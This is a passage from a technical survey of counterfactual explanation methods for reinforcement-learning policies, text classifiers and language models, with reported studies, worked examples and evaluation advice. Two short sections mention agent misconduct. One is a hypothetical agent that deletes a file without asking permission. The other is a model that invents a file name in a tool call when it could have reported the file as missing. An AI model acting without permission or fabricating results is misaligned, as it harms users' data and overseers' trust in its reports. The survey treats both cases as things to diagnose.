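Every method found an explanation for 99% of the states. The generative model needed about 14 hours of training before it could produce any. RACCER-Advance took 35 seconds per explanation, so it could produce more than 1,400 in that time. Training is therefore worthwhile only for someone who needs many explanations of one policy or an immediate answer. Explanations counted as plausible if they obeyed three rules about station capacity, which a simulator enforces automatically.

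All of these explanations change many factors. Even the tree search changed 31% of 38 factors, or about twelve, because a simulator can't move one bicycle while keeping the weather and everything else fixed. A reader would struggle to see which of the twelve changes mattered unless the explanation also reported which smaller combinations are enough to change the output.

The search tries different actions from the same state, so a simulator also has to be able to return to any chosen moment. The researchers had to add this function to the bike-sharing environment. A real system can't be reset this way, and recorded data doesn't include the results of actions that weren't taken.

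### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method to try first | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A large log, but no rules or simulator | nearest recorded state, then undo differences | far away, or impossible after undoing |
| A table of mixed data and a small model | solver with a likelihood term or threshold | runs out of time, or rejects rare but real inputs |
| A large policy and a fast check for valid states | greedy search, then evolutionary search if it gets stuck | misses linked changes, or differs between runs |
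| Screens or large grids, with many explanations needed quickly | translation between actions, with the policy run again on every result | wrong action or impossible state |
| Mostly numerical data and a classifier with gradients | diffusion | changes factors that don't matter |
| A simulator that can be reset, and a question about what to do next | RACCER or RACCER-Advance | slow, and sometimes trivial |
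| A simulator that can be reset, and a question about what might have been | RACCER-Rewind | slow, with many factors changed at once |

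## Counterfactual edits to text

Text combines most of the difficulties described so far. The vocabulary is so large that even checking every pair of replacements in a short sentence takes too long. An edit can also insert or delete words, so the number of factors isn't fixed. The words depend on each other. Changing "a dog is" to "three dogs are" takes three replacements, and stopping after one or two leaves an ungrammatical phrase. Invalid edits are also harder to filter out than in chess, where a short program can reject a board with no king, because no short program can tell whether a sentence makes sense.

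Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, use the example "It is great for kids". Suppose a classifier labels this sentence positive, and that either of two edits turns the label negative:

- "It is refund for kids"
- "It is not great for kids"

Each takes a single edit. The first suggests that the classifier treats "refund" as a sign of a complaint, which a developer might want to know. But the sentence has no right label and resembles nothing in the training data, so the flip doesn't show how the classifier would treat "refund" in a real review. The second is a sentence people write, and its correct label is negative, so the flip shows that the classifier takes account of "not". Fluent edits can be informative even when they don't cause a flip. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, "It is great for no one" is still classified as positive, so the classifier handles "not" but misses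 another form of negation.

### Masking words and refilling them

The usual way to find fluent edits is to remove some words and let a language model fill the gaps. A language model gives probabilities for missing or upcoming words, so its fillings tend to fit the surrounding text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, turned this into a search for small targeted edits:

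1. Rank the words by their influence on the classifier, using the gradient of the wanted label's score.
2. Mask a share of the words, starting with the most influential.
3. Give the masked text and the wanted label to the language model, and sample several ways of filling the gaps.
4. Run the classifier on each result.
5. Mask a smaller share if one of the results flips the label and a larger share if none does.
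6. If no share works, keep the most promising texts and start another round from them.

The search uses the gradient only to choose where to edit. The classifier then classifies complete texts made of real words, so the search avoids the fractional inputs that Wachter and colleagues encountered.

Before the search, Ross and colleagues train the language model, a version of T5, on texts from the classifier's training data. They mask the influential words, put the label in front of the text and train the model to restore the masked words, so it learns which words go with which label. On film reviews, MiCE changed 17% of the words on average with the labels, and 37% when Ross and colleagues left them out of both training and search.

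In each round, the search blanks out four different shares of each text, between 0 and 55%, and fills the blanks in 15 ways for each share. It keeps the best three texts for the next round. Three rounds take at most 60 + 180 + 180 = 420 runs of the classifier. Editing a film review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average.

| Task | Label flipped | Words changed | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
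| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99% | 26% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 92% | 33% | 0.98 |

These edits are small but not minimal. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might be enough to flip the label. The search also assumes that if masking 20% of the words works, masking 30% will too, which may not hold because the fillings are random. In a 230-word review, a 17% edit is about 40 changes. Undoing them one at a time, as with recorded states, would take at most 820 runs of the classifier, but undoing a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical.

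There may also be many small edits that flip the label. For 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with edits that people had written to reverse the meaning. People changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed about 30% of the words that people had changed. An edit therefore shows one change that is enough to flip the label, and other words may matter just as much.

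The smallest edits revealed a fault in the classifier. One review was full of praise and ended with "7/10", and changing the score to "4/10" made the classifier label it negative. Ross and colleagues looked at 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words and found the words that MiCE removed unusually often. When the target label was negative, four of the top five were high scores such as "10/10". The classifier had apparently learned to give the score more weight than the text. Few people would praise everything about a film and give it 4 out of 10, so a check for coherence would have rejected this edit and hidden the fault.

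Polyjuice generates edits without using the classifier. Wu and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. The user can choose a type of edit, such as negation, insertion or a change of quantity, and mark where it should go. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, the edits explain a classifier only after someone filters them for those that change its prediction. The same pool of edits can therefore be used with any classifier, and it includes fluent edits that should have changed the prediction but didn't. However, nothing steers the generator towards edits that change the prediction, or towards the smallest such edit.

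Wu and colleagues trained Polyjuice on general sentence pairs and excluded data related to their test tasks, so *TIGTEC* (2023) is only partly right to object that Polyjuice needs example counterfactuals to learn from and that many tasks have none. However, their pilot study suggested that, for two of their three tasks, randomly chosen Polyjuice edits were no more useful as training data than the same number of ordinary examples. They suspected that the generator lacked the domain knowledge to find the changes that matter. A general-purpose language model can now do the editing without special training. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) prompt one to write the edits and use feedback from the model whose prediction the edits should flip, although their aim is to train a smaller model to imitate that model.

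### Fluency as plausibility

For text, "plausible" usually means likely according to a language model. The model scores a text by adding up the logarithm of each word's probability given the words before it:

log p(text) = Σᵢ log p(wordᵢ | word₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁)

Wu and colleagues reject an edit if this score, under GPT-2, falls more than 10 points below the original's. With natural logarithms, the edited text can be up to 22,000 times less probable than the original. This limit can still exclude short insertions, because every extra word lowers the score. Three inserted words with a probability of 1 in 50 each lower it by 11.7 points, so the edit is rejected unless they make the later words easier to predict. Crowd workers judged that 76% to 86% of the Polyjuice sentences they rated, depending on the task, were likely written by a native speaker.

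Ross and colleagues instead mask each word in turn, measure a language model's loss in predicting it, and average the losses over the text. The fluency ratio in the table above is the edited text's average divided by the original's, so a ratio of 1 means the two texts are equally predictable. An average doesn't penalize length, but it can hide a single bad word. If the average loss over 230 words is 2, one nonsensical word with a loss of 12 raises it by only about 2%.

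Both scores favour common phrasing. "It is great for adults" scores higher than "It is great for beekeepers", although both make sense. Wu and colleagues concede that a strict filter may remove surprising but fluent edits. MiCE's results show this bias. The ratio is below 1 on all three tasks, so the edited texts were slightly more predictable than what people had written. On the 76 film reviews, the ratio was 0.95 for MiCE and 1.01 for human edits. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because T5 is also the model that MiCE trains to write the edits.

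The bias matters most when the original text is unusual, for example when it is in dialect or contains a second-language writer's mistakes. The search then tends to replace those features with standard phrasing. If the label flips, the reader can't tell whether the new meaning or the more conventional style caused it.

### Language models that edit their own inputs

If the classifier is a language model, one can also ask it to write the counterfactual. To test the counterfactual's validity, one gives the altered text to the same model in a new conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence it. Minimality is much harder to test, because nobody can check every shorter edit to a paragraph.

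In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this by choosing tasks small enough to list every input. The models had to predict whether someone's income exceeds $50,000 from age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had two to four discrete factors and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, written out as sentences. They ran each of seven language models on every input, so for each one they knew the nearest input that changed the model's prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual, either without further conditions or with the instruction to make the change as small as possible under Gower's distance.

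| | No further conditions | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Nearest flip found, average over models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid answers (income, houses, heart) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

Excess distance is how much further a model's counterfactual is from the original input than the nearest input that flips its prediction, on a scale where 1 is the span of the whole dataset. Without further conditions, the models changed the input more than necessary. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 responded 46% of the time with the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This counterfactual is valid, but it tells us almost nothing about where o3's prediction changes. When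 the models had to make the smallest possible change, they usually changed the input too little to flip their prediction. No model's counterfactuals were both reliably valid and close to minimal.

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes. The most likely one is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model wrote as if some other system would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answer at each step raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers weren't the main cause, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals were invalid under all 50 wordings of the income question. Arithmetic wasn't the main cause either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four inputs under Gower's distance at least 98% of the time.

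In these tasks, running the model on all 1,600 houses is certain to find the nearest flip, so there is no need to ask the model for it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried rewarding this by training models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The trained models did substantially better, even on prompts from a source absent from the training data. Their task is easier than finding the nearest flip, though, because the model is given the edit and only has to predict its effect.

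### Larger models and rationales

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied the effect of model size by testing ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one task, the models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model gave its answer, wrote a minimally edited version of the input meant to reverse that answer, and then classified the edited version.

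The study also compared three ways of asking for the edit. In the baseline, the model received the text and its predicted label. In the second version, it wrote the edit in the same conversation as its original answer. In the third, it first gave a short rationale listing the words that had caused its answer, then changed only those words. The table gives the flip rates for six of the models.

| Model | Reviews, baseline | Reviews, rationale first | Sentence pairs, baseline | Sentence pairs, rationale first |
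|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3% | 4% | 22% | 11% |
| LLaMA 8B | 80% | 94% | 65% | 64% |
| LLaMA 70B | 82% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 12% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 83% | 94% | 92% |

Across all settings, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with about 12 percentage points more flips. On film reviews, however, most of the gain came below 8 billion parameters. The baseline flip rate rose by only two points from LLaMA 8B to 70B, whereas the average trend would imply a rise of about 37 points over those three or so doublings. This may be why Mayne and colleagues, whose smallest open model had 27 billion parameters, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. Very small models may also have low flip rates because they give nearly the same answer to every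 text, in which case the correlation partly reflects how well they classify.

Asking for a rationale first made the edits smaller in 15 of 20 settings. It also made them more human-like in 15 of 20, meaning that more of the changed words were ones human annotators had marked as evidence. In Kalyvas and colleagues' example, the original review is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The baseline changes the ending to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" with seven word edits. Asking for a rationale first changes it to "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience" with three.

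The flip rate did not reliably improve. It was higher than the baseline in 11 settings and lower in nine, including all six that used the three largest Qwen models. It was lower than in the single-conversation version in 13 of the 20 settings. A reader judging the edits by eye would probably prefer those with a rationale, even where they were less likely to be valid.

The high flip rates don't contradict the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found, although both studies asked for minimal changes. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is a much bigger step towards the other label than adding a year to someone's age, so an edit to a review can easily go well past the point where the label changes. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that their edits were the smallest that would have worked.

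The results for sentence pairs need some caution. In the example prompts, the model has to say whether "An animal is running outside" implies "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field", and the example answer is yes, but it is the second sentence that implies the first. If the test prompts contained the same reversal, the flip rates for this task are based on answers to a question with the sentences in the wrong order.

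### Predicting answers to altered questions

A self-explanation that isn't a valid counterfactual could still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" in place of "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" They predicted the model's answer to the altered question, with or without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer.

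Explanations seemed to help when other language models did the predicting. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two predictors and 15 for the stronger. These gains may partly come from the predictors guessing more often, since they could decline to predict an answer for lack of information. Without an explanation, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that declining to guess counted as an error.

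With explanations, the accuracy of 28 human participants rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a persuasive detail leads people away from a correct prediction. They conclude that explanations improve accuracy for both people and models, but the human results mainly show that people became more confident. The language models are also a poor substitute for people here, since they matched the human predictions only about 60% of the time.

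Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a network's internal activity help a strong language model predict if a given edit will change another model's behaviour. Three such tools did not improve its predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

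### Altered prompts and sampling noise

A language-model agent chooses actions, such as calling a program or sending a message, based on a prompt. A counterfactual explanation of an action is a small change to the prompt that would have led to a different action. But as with the chess puzzles earlier, the agent usually draws its output at random. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that the output might change when the same prompt is run again without any edit. Suppose an agent deletes a file in 60% of runs and asks for permission in the other 40%. Two runs of an identical prompt then differ 48% of the time, so comparing one run before an edit with one run after it shows almost nothing about the edit's effect.

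Goethals and colleagues therefore define the flip in terms of probabilities. They treat the language model and a classifier of its output as one system, and ask which parts of the prompt make a given kind of output more likely. For an agent, the classifier can record which action the agent took. Their method replaces words or whole sentences with underscores, which indicate to the model that text was removed. Masking sentences takes fewer runs than masking words. With 30 runs per edit, masking each word of a 200-word prompt in turn takes 6,000 runs, while masking each of its ten sentences takes 300.

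Karvonen and colleagues compared error rates before and after an edit. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the researchers' software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

Smaller differences need more care. If an action occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the number of times it occurs in two sets of 30 runs will differ by eight or more about 5% of the time. A search that tries 200 useless edits would find about ten that seem to work. Rerunning the best candidates with fresh samples and reporting only the new rates corrects for this. Karvonen and colleagues also count an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, count it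 as having no effect if the rate moves by at most 15, and leave out everything in between. With 30 runs each, chance alone would produce a 50-point difference less than once in 5,000 comparisons.

Some of the cases involve agents. In one, a model invented a file name for a tool call (a request for another program to do something) when the prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". With that rule removed, the model reported that the file was missing. The rule had apparently left it no way to report the problem, and a developer could fix this by changing one line. Another language model chose which edits to test, usually between 5 and 15 per case, and did not search for the smallest one. There is good evidence that these explanations identify causes of the behaviour, but a smaller edit might have had the same effect.

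One can also edit a later step of an agent's run, since each step becomes part of the input for the next. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for changes to a single step that make a failed run succeed, and keeps the one that leaves the most tokens unchanged. It compares tokens position by position, so inserting one word at the start of a step shifts all the others and counts as a nearly complete rewrite. Edit distance would avoid this problem.

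Comparing rates shows how an edit affects the agent in general, but someone investigating an accident may want to know what the agent would have done on that occasion. For agents that control equipment, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) answers this by replaying the run with the edited prompt and the original random numbers. The agent draws each token by adding a random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and choosing the option with the largest total. Because the replay reuses these numbers, an edit that doesn't affect the probabilities can't change the action.

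Suppose an agent has a 0.6 probability of deleting a file and a 0.4 probability of asking first, and the random numbers for the two actions are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the natural log of its action's probability gives −0.31 and −0.42, so the agent takes the action with the higher total and deletes the file. If an edited prompt changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the totals become −0.40 and −0.30, and the agent asks first. The edit changes the outcome of this run, but over many runs it would only reduce deletions from 60% to 55%. Replaying a run also requires the original random numbers, which someone who uses a model through a company's service usually can't get.

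## Checking an explanation before relying on it

Anyone who presents a counterfactual explanation makes up to three claims: that the altered input flips the output, that nothing closer does, and that the altered input is plausible in some stated sense. Search methods differ in which of these they guarantee, so it is safer to test the finished result, whatever produced it. These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

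1. Run the original model on the final altered input, with every factor at a definite value.
2. Undo each change separately, then undo them in combinations.
3. Test plausibility with a check that the search did not use.
4. List the other flips at the same distance.
5. Repeat the search with a second reasonable distance.
6. Try the altered input on a retrained policy.

If the first check fails, there is no explanation. A failure later in the list only limits what one can say about the flip.

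### Running the original model

For a deterministic policy, running the policy once on a counterfactual input is enough to check whether it produces the wanted action. The run must use the policy itself, not a stand-in or a predictor trained alongside the generator. Huber and colleagues ran five Atari agents on generated screens. Screens from their own method produced the wanted action 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method of Olson and colleagues. A viewer can't tell which screens worked by looking at them.

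The test also needs the agent's whole input. These agents see the last four frames of the game, but Huber and colleagues' generator produces only one, so the researchers used four copies of it. The agents therefore reacted to a game in which nothing was moving, which may have changed some of their actions.

Olson and colleagues warned in 2019 against ranking explanations by the probability of the wanted action, because obviously unrealistic screens and adversarial changes too small to see can both raise it. The same warning applies to a confirmed flip, which proves only validity.

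### Undoing the changes

Suppose an explanation changes k factors. Three tests give increasingly strong results.

| Test | Runs of the model | What it proves if no smaller or closer flip turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Undo each change alone | k | each change is necessary while the others stay in place |
| Undo every combination | 2^k − 2 | no part of the change is enough |
| Try every closer input | depends on the number of factors | the explanation is minimal under the chosen distance |

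The first test, undoing each change on its own, can miss unnecessary changes. For example, suppose a staircase light has three switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. All three start down, and a search returns the input with all three up. Undoing any one change leaves two switches up and the light off, so every change looks necessary. But undoing any two changes leaves one switch up and the light on, so a single change is enough.

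Testing every smaller combination of an explanation's changes would show whether some of them are enough on their own. This takes six runs for three changes and 4,094 for twelve. It can't rule out a shorter explanation that uses a different factor, because it tests only the factors that the explanation already changes. For a chess explanation with three changed squares, proving that no shorter one exists means checking all 291,072 boards that differ from the original in one or two squares, which takes about half a minute at 10,000 positions a second.

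One can also partly undo a change to an ordered factor. If an income of £45,000 flips a loan decision, £40,000 might flip it too. When a smaller change works but gives an implausible input, the writer should explain that the extra change keeps the input plausible.

### A separate test of plausibility

A search that maximizes a plausibility score tends to find inputs that score higher than they should. Checking those inputs with the same score repeats the errors. A second test can use rules, hand-labelled examples, a model trained on separate data, or human judges.

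Olson and colleagues had 30 people who were not experts in machine learning play Space Invaders for five minutes and then rate the realism of 30 screens from 1 (lowest) to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated counterfactuals 4.00, and screens from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference of almost a full point between real and generated screens was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they looked equally real. The ratings also measure only appearance. Someone who has played for five minutes can spot a missing ship but probably can't judge whether a position could arise in play.

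### Ties and the stories they allow

When several flips are equally close, a person who shows only one of them can choose which factor appears to have decided the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and any one of three changes would reverse the decision: a higher income band, a salaried job instead of self-employment, or a different postcode. The bank can report the income band and appear prudent, while an applicant who suspects discrimination can report the postcode. Both statements are true, and both changes are minimal under the Hamming distance.

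Counting the action flips for each factor describes all 13 tied counterfactuals in the Taxi pick-up example without favouring any one of them. Changing the taxi's row or column flips the action in 8 of 8 cases, changing the passenger's place in 4 of 4, and changing the destination in 1 of 3. The policy therefore responds to where the taxi and passenger are, and the destination hardly matters here. Showing only the destination flip would wrongly suggest that the action depends mainly on the destination.

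If only a few flips tie, an explanation can join them with "or", as in the closest-world explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues. Their tree models usually had too many ties for that, so grouping will often be necessary. Anyone who must show only one flip should decide how to choose it before seeing the results, and report how many others tied.

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) gives a different reason to show several counterfactuals. A single one may depend on a fact the person can't change, even though changing another fact, which they can change, would also alter the decision. A varied selection helps, but someone still chooses what to include, so the total number of counterfactuals remains useful.

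### A second distance and a second policy

Repeating the search with another distance shows which explanations depend on the choice of distance. In the Taxi example, moving the taxi one square south or east is a closest flip under all four distances compared earlier (Hamming, hybrid, Gower and number of actions). Moving the passenger to Green is a closest flip only under Hamming and hybrid. This explanation can still be correct, but it should be reported with the name of the distance used.

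Retraining the policy from new random starting weights shows whether a flip is specific to one network, as with the impossible states discussed earlier. The first step is to confirm that each new network still picks up the passenger in the original state, since otherwise there is no pickup to flip. Five networks are enough for a rough answer, because if only half of all such networks flipped in the altered state, all five would flip about 3% of the time.

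If the counterfactual doesn't flip the new networks' outputs, it still explains the original network, because that network hasn't changed. But the result matters to someone who plans to make the suggested change, because that change may no longer produce the desired decision under the next version of the policy.

### What a single counterfactual supports

An explanation that passes every check supports a statement about one altered input, such as "If the taxi had been one square south and everything else had been the same, the policy would have driven north instead of picking up." It doesn't support the general claim that the policy picks up because of the taxi's row. When the passenger is waiting at Yellow and the taxi is directly north of it, moving the taxi one square south makes the policy pick up instead of drive. The same change has the opposite effect because the policy's choice depends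 on whether the taxi and passenger share a square.

If changing a single factor changes the policy's action, the policy's output depends on that factor in at least one state. When an explanation changes several factors, undoing them one at a time shows the same for each change whose removal restores the original action.

A broader claim requires testing more inputs. Applying the same change in a few hundred states and reporting how often the action flips would show whether the pattern is general. Conjunctive counterfactuals guarantee the new output over a whole region, so they support claims about that region but not about inputs outside it.

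### Comparing two methods fairly

Papers usually compare methods by their success rate and by the average distance of their successful results. A method can lower that average by failing on the states that need the largest changes. In the invented example below, two methods each try to explain 100 states, and the table gives the average number of changed factors.

| States | Number | Method A | Method B |
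|---|---|---|---|
| Both find a flip | 50 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Only A finds one | 40 | 6.0 | none |
| Only B finds one | 5 | none | 3.0 |
| Neither finds one | 5 | none | none |

Methods A and B both explain 50 of the states, and on those A changes fewer factors on average (2.0, against 2.4 for B). A also finds flips for 40 states that B fails on, changing 6.0 factors on average, and B finds flips for 5 states that A fails on, changing 3.0. Over all the flips each method finds, A changes (50 × 2.0 + 40 × 6.0) / 90 = 3.8 factors on average and B changes (50 × 2.4 + 5 × 3.0) / 55 = 2.5. B's overall average is lower only because it fails on the 40 states that need large changes.

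The comparison on shared successes is fair but covers only half of the states, so the report should also give the success rates, 90% for A and 55% for B. Assigning each failure a fixed distance would combine distance and success rate into one figure, but which method comes out ahead can depend on the distance chosen. If a failure counts as five changes, B has the lower average, 3.6 against 3.9. If it counts as ten, A has the lower average, 4.4 against 5.9. Reporting the share of all 100 states that each method explains within one change, two changes and so on avoids having to choose a distance for failures.

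Real results show the same effect. On small neural networks, the sampling method Growing Spheres found a flip for 3,692 of the 3,755 predictions that Ignatiev and colleagues tested. Their own conjunctive explanations changed 2.06 factors on average over all the predictions, but 1.88 over those where Growing Spheres succeeded, so they must have averaged nearly 13 changes on the 63 where it failed. Leaving out those 63, fewer than 2% of the cases, lowered the average by 9%. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing explanation sizes only where both methods succeeded.

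Gajcin and Dusparic's comparison of RACCER with *GANterfactual-RL* is harder to interpret. *GANterfactual-RL* produced an answer to every question but RACCER missed some, so their average numbers of changed factors are taken over different sets of questions.

Even a fair comparison of distances doesn't show which explanations people would choose. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that the usual distances have no psychological basis, so they can't establish what people will find acceptable. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers preferred the explanation chosen by closeness in only 64% of cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares metrics with ratings from 167 people, who judged, for example, whether each explanation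 was satisfying. But a metric that matched such ratings perfectly would still only measure approval, and people can approve of an explanation without learning anything from it.

### Tests with people

Few methods are tested with people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included such a test. For policies, Olson and colleagues followed their 2019 experiment with a larger one in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). The table compares these studies with those of Huber and colleagues and of Gajcin and Dusparic.

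| Study | People analysed | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 30 | rate one's own understanding of an agent | before and after | 15 rose, 8 fell, 7 stayed the same |
| *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* | 60 | say which of two agents is flawed | generated or recorded states, before and after | generated: 57% to 90% correct; recorded: 63% to 47% |
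| Huber and colleagues | 81 | name the object that matters most to each of three agents | no explanations, or Olson and colleagues' method | 1.65 points out of 3, against 0.80 and 1.18 |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | 121 | predict an agent's actions in new states | *GANterfactual-RL* | 76% correct, against 71% |
| Warren and colleagues | 127 | predict an app's verdict on drivers' alcohol levels | causal explanations, or none | 64% correct, against 61% and 59% |

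The 2019 result is weak because it relied on people's own judgment of how well they understood, had no comparison group and was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

The follow-up gave participants an objective task, identifying which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship, but the two scored about equally, and people could not reliably tell them apart on video. Each participant then studied ten explanations per agent, noted which objects the agent seemed to attend to, saw a chart of their own answers and chose again. Of the 30 people who saw generated counterfactuals, 27 then identified the flawed agent, and 60% also named the flaw. The other 30 saw the nearest recorded frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent took another action. Their accuracy fell, though not significantly (p = 0.14), and only 17% named the flaw. Both groups saw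 a chart of their answers and chose twice, so those steps alone don't explain the first group's improvement.

This is good evidence that the generated screens helped with this task, but not that they were valid. When Huber and colleagues ran the same two agents on screens from the same method, only 17% to 18% of the screens led the agent to choose the wanted action. People could still succeed just by noticing that the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's generated counterfactuals. The recorded frames were real but often far from the original, and in one example the ship did move, which hid the flaw.

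Huber and colleagues therefore chose a harder task. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards: one mainly for eating blue ghosts, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. After seeing five states per agent, people had to pick the object that mattered most to that agent. People who were given *GANterfactual-RL* explanations scored about twice as high as those given none. However, the groups may not have been quite comparable. Each began with 30 people, and the study excluded, among others, anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals. That rule could not exclude anyone from the group without explanations, which kept all 30 members, while the *GANterfactual-RL* group kept 23.

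Understanding an agent's strategy did not help people choose between agents. The three groups did about equally well when asked which Pacman agent should play on their behalf if they wanted to score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that the choice also requires knowing the game, since an agent that takes risks can score more than one that lives longer.

RACCER's advantage in prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.0185) but small, about one more correct answer out of 20 per person. Everyone in the study received explanations, so the result can't show how much either method helped. RACCER had no advantage in helping people choose between a cheap agent and a fast one. With RACCER, 53% chose correctly, compared with 59% with *GANterfactual-RL*, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

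### Categories and continuous factors

Warren and colleagues asked whether people learn more easily about categories than about continuous factors. Their app used a standard formula to calculate whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Two factors were categories (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty) and three were numbers (units drunk, body weight and the length of the drinking period). People judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 new ones without it. During the first 40, one group saw counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw causal statements such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a third saw only whether the person was over the limit.

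Accuracy improved between the two stages for categorical features but not for numerical ones. This happened whichever explanation people saw, so the improvement seems to come from practice with the categories rather than from counterfactuals about them. Counterfactuals raised overall accuracy compared with the verdict alone, but not significantly compared with causal statements.

Explanations are not always easy to follow when inputs are discrete. Both categorical features had only two values, while the test cases contained 36 different weights and 60 different durations. Warren and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of values rose, and they suggest that the number of values may matter more than the type of factor. A chess square has 13 possible contents and a word position may have 50,000, so neither is much like a two-valued feature such as a full or empty stomach.

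### Liking an explanation and predicting the policy

Ratings of an explanation can be misleading in either direction. All 60 people in the follow-up by Olson and colleagues called the explanations useful, including the 30 who did no better after seeing them. Warren and colleagues' participants found counterfactuals more satisfying and trustworthy than causal statements but did not predict significantly better with them. In Huber and colleagues' study, people who saw no explanations were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older method's counterfactuals (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5), even though they scored lower on understanding. Some participants complained about visual faults in the generated screens. The two groups in Kuhl and colleagues' study gave similar ratings, although one fed its aliens better.

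Gajcin and Dusparic found that people rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete than the alternative, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. The result for actionability is disappointing because RACCER searches specifically for states a user could reach.

A study should measure participants' performance and satisfaction separately, and include a group that sees the same original states without counterfactuals. The most direct measure of performance is how well participants predict actions in new states, but it doesn't suit every environment. The follow-up by Olson and colleagues avoided it because earlier research had found that people given explanations sometimes predicted the actions of game-playing agents less accurately than random guessing would. In such environments, researchers can instead test whether participants find a planted fault,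 as long as the explanations also pass the validity check.
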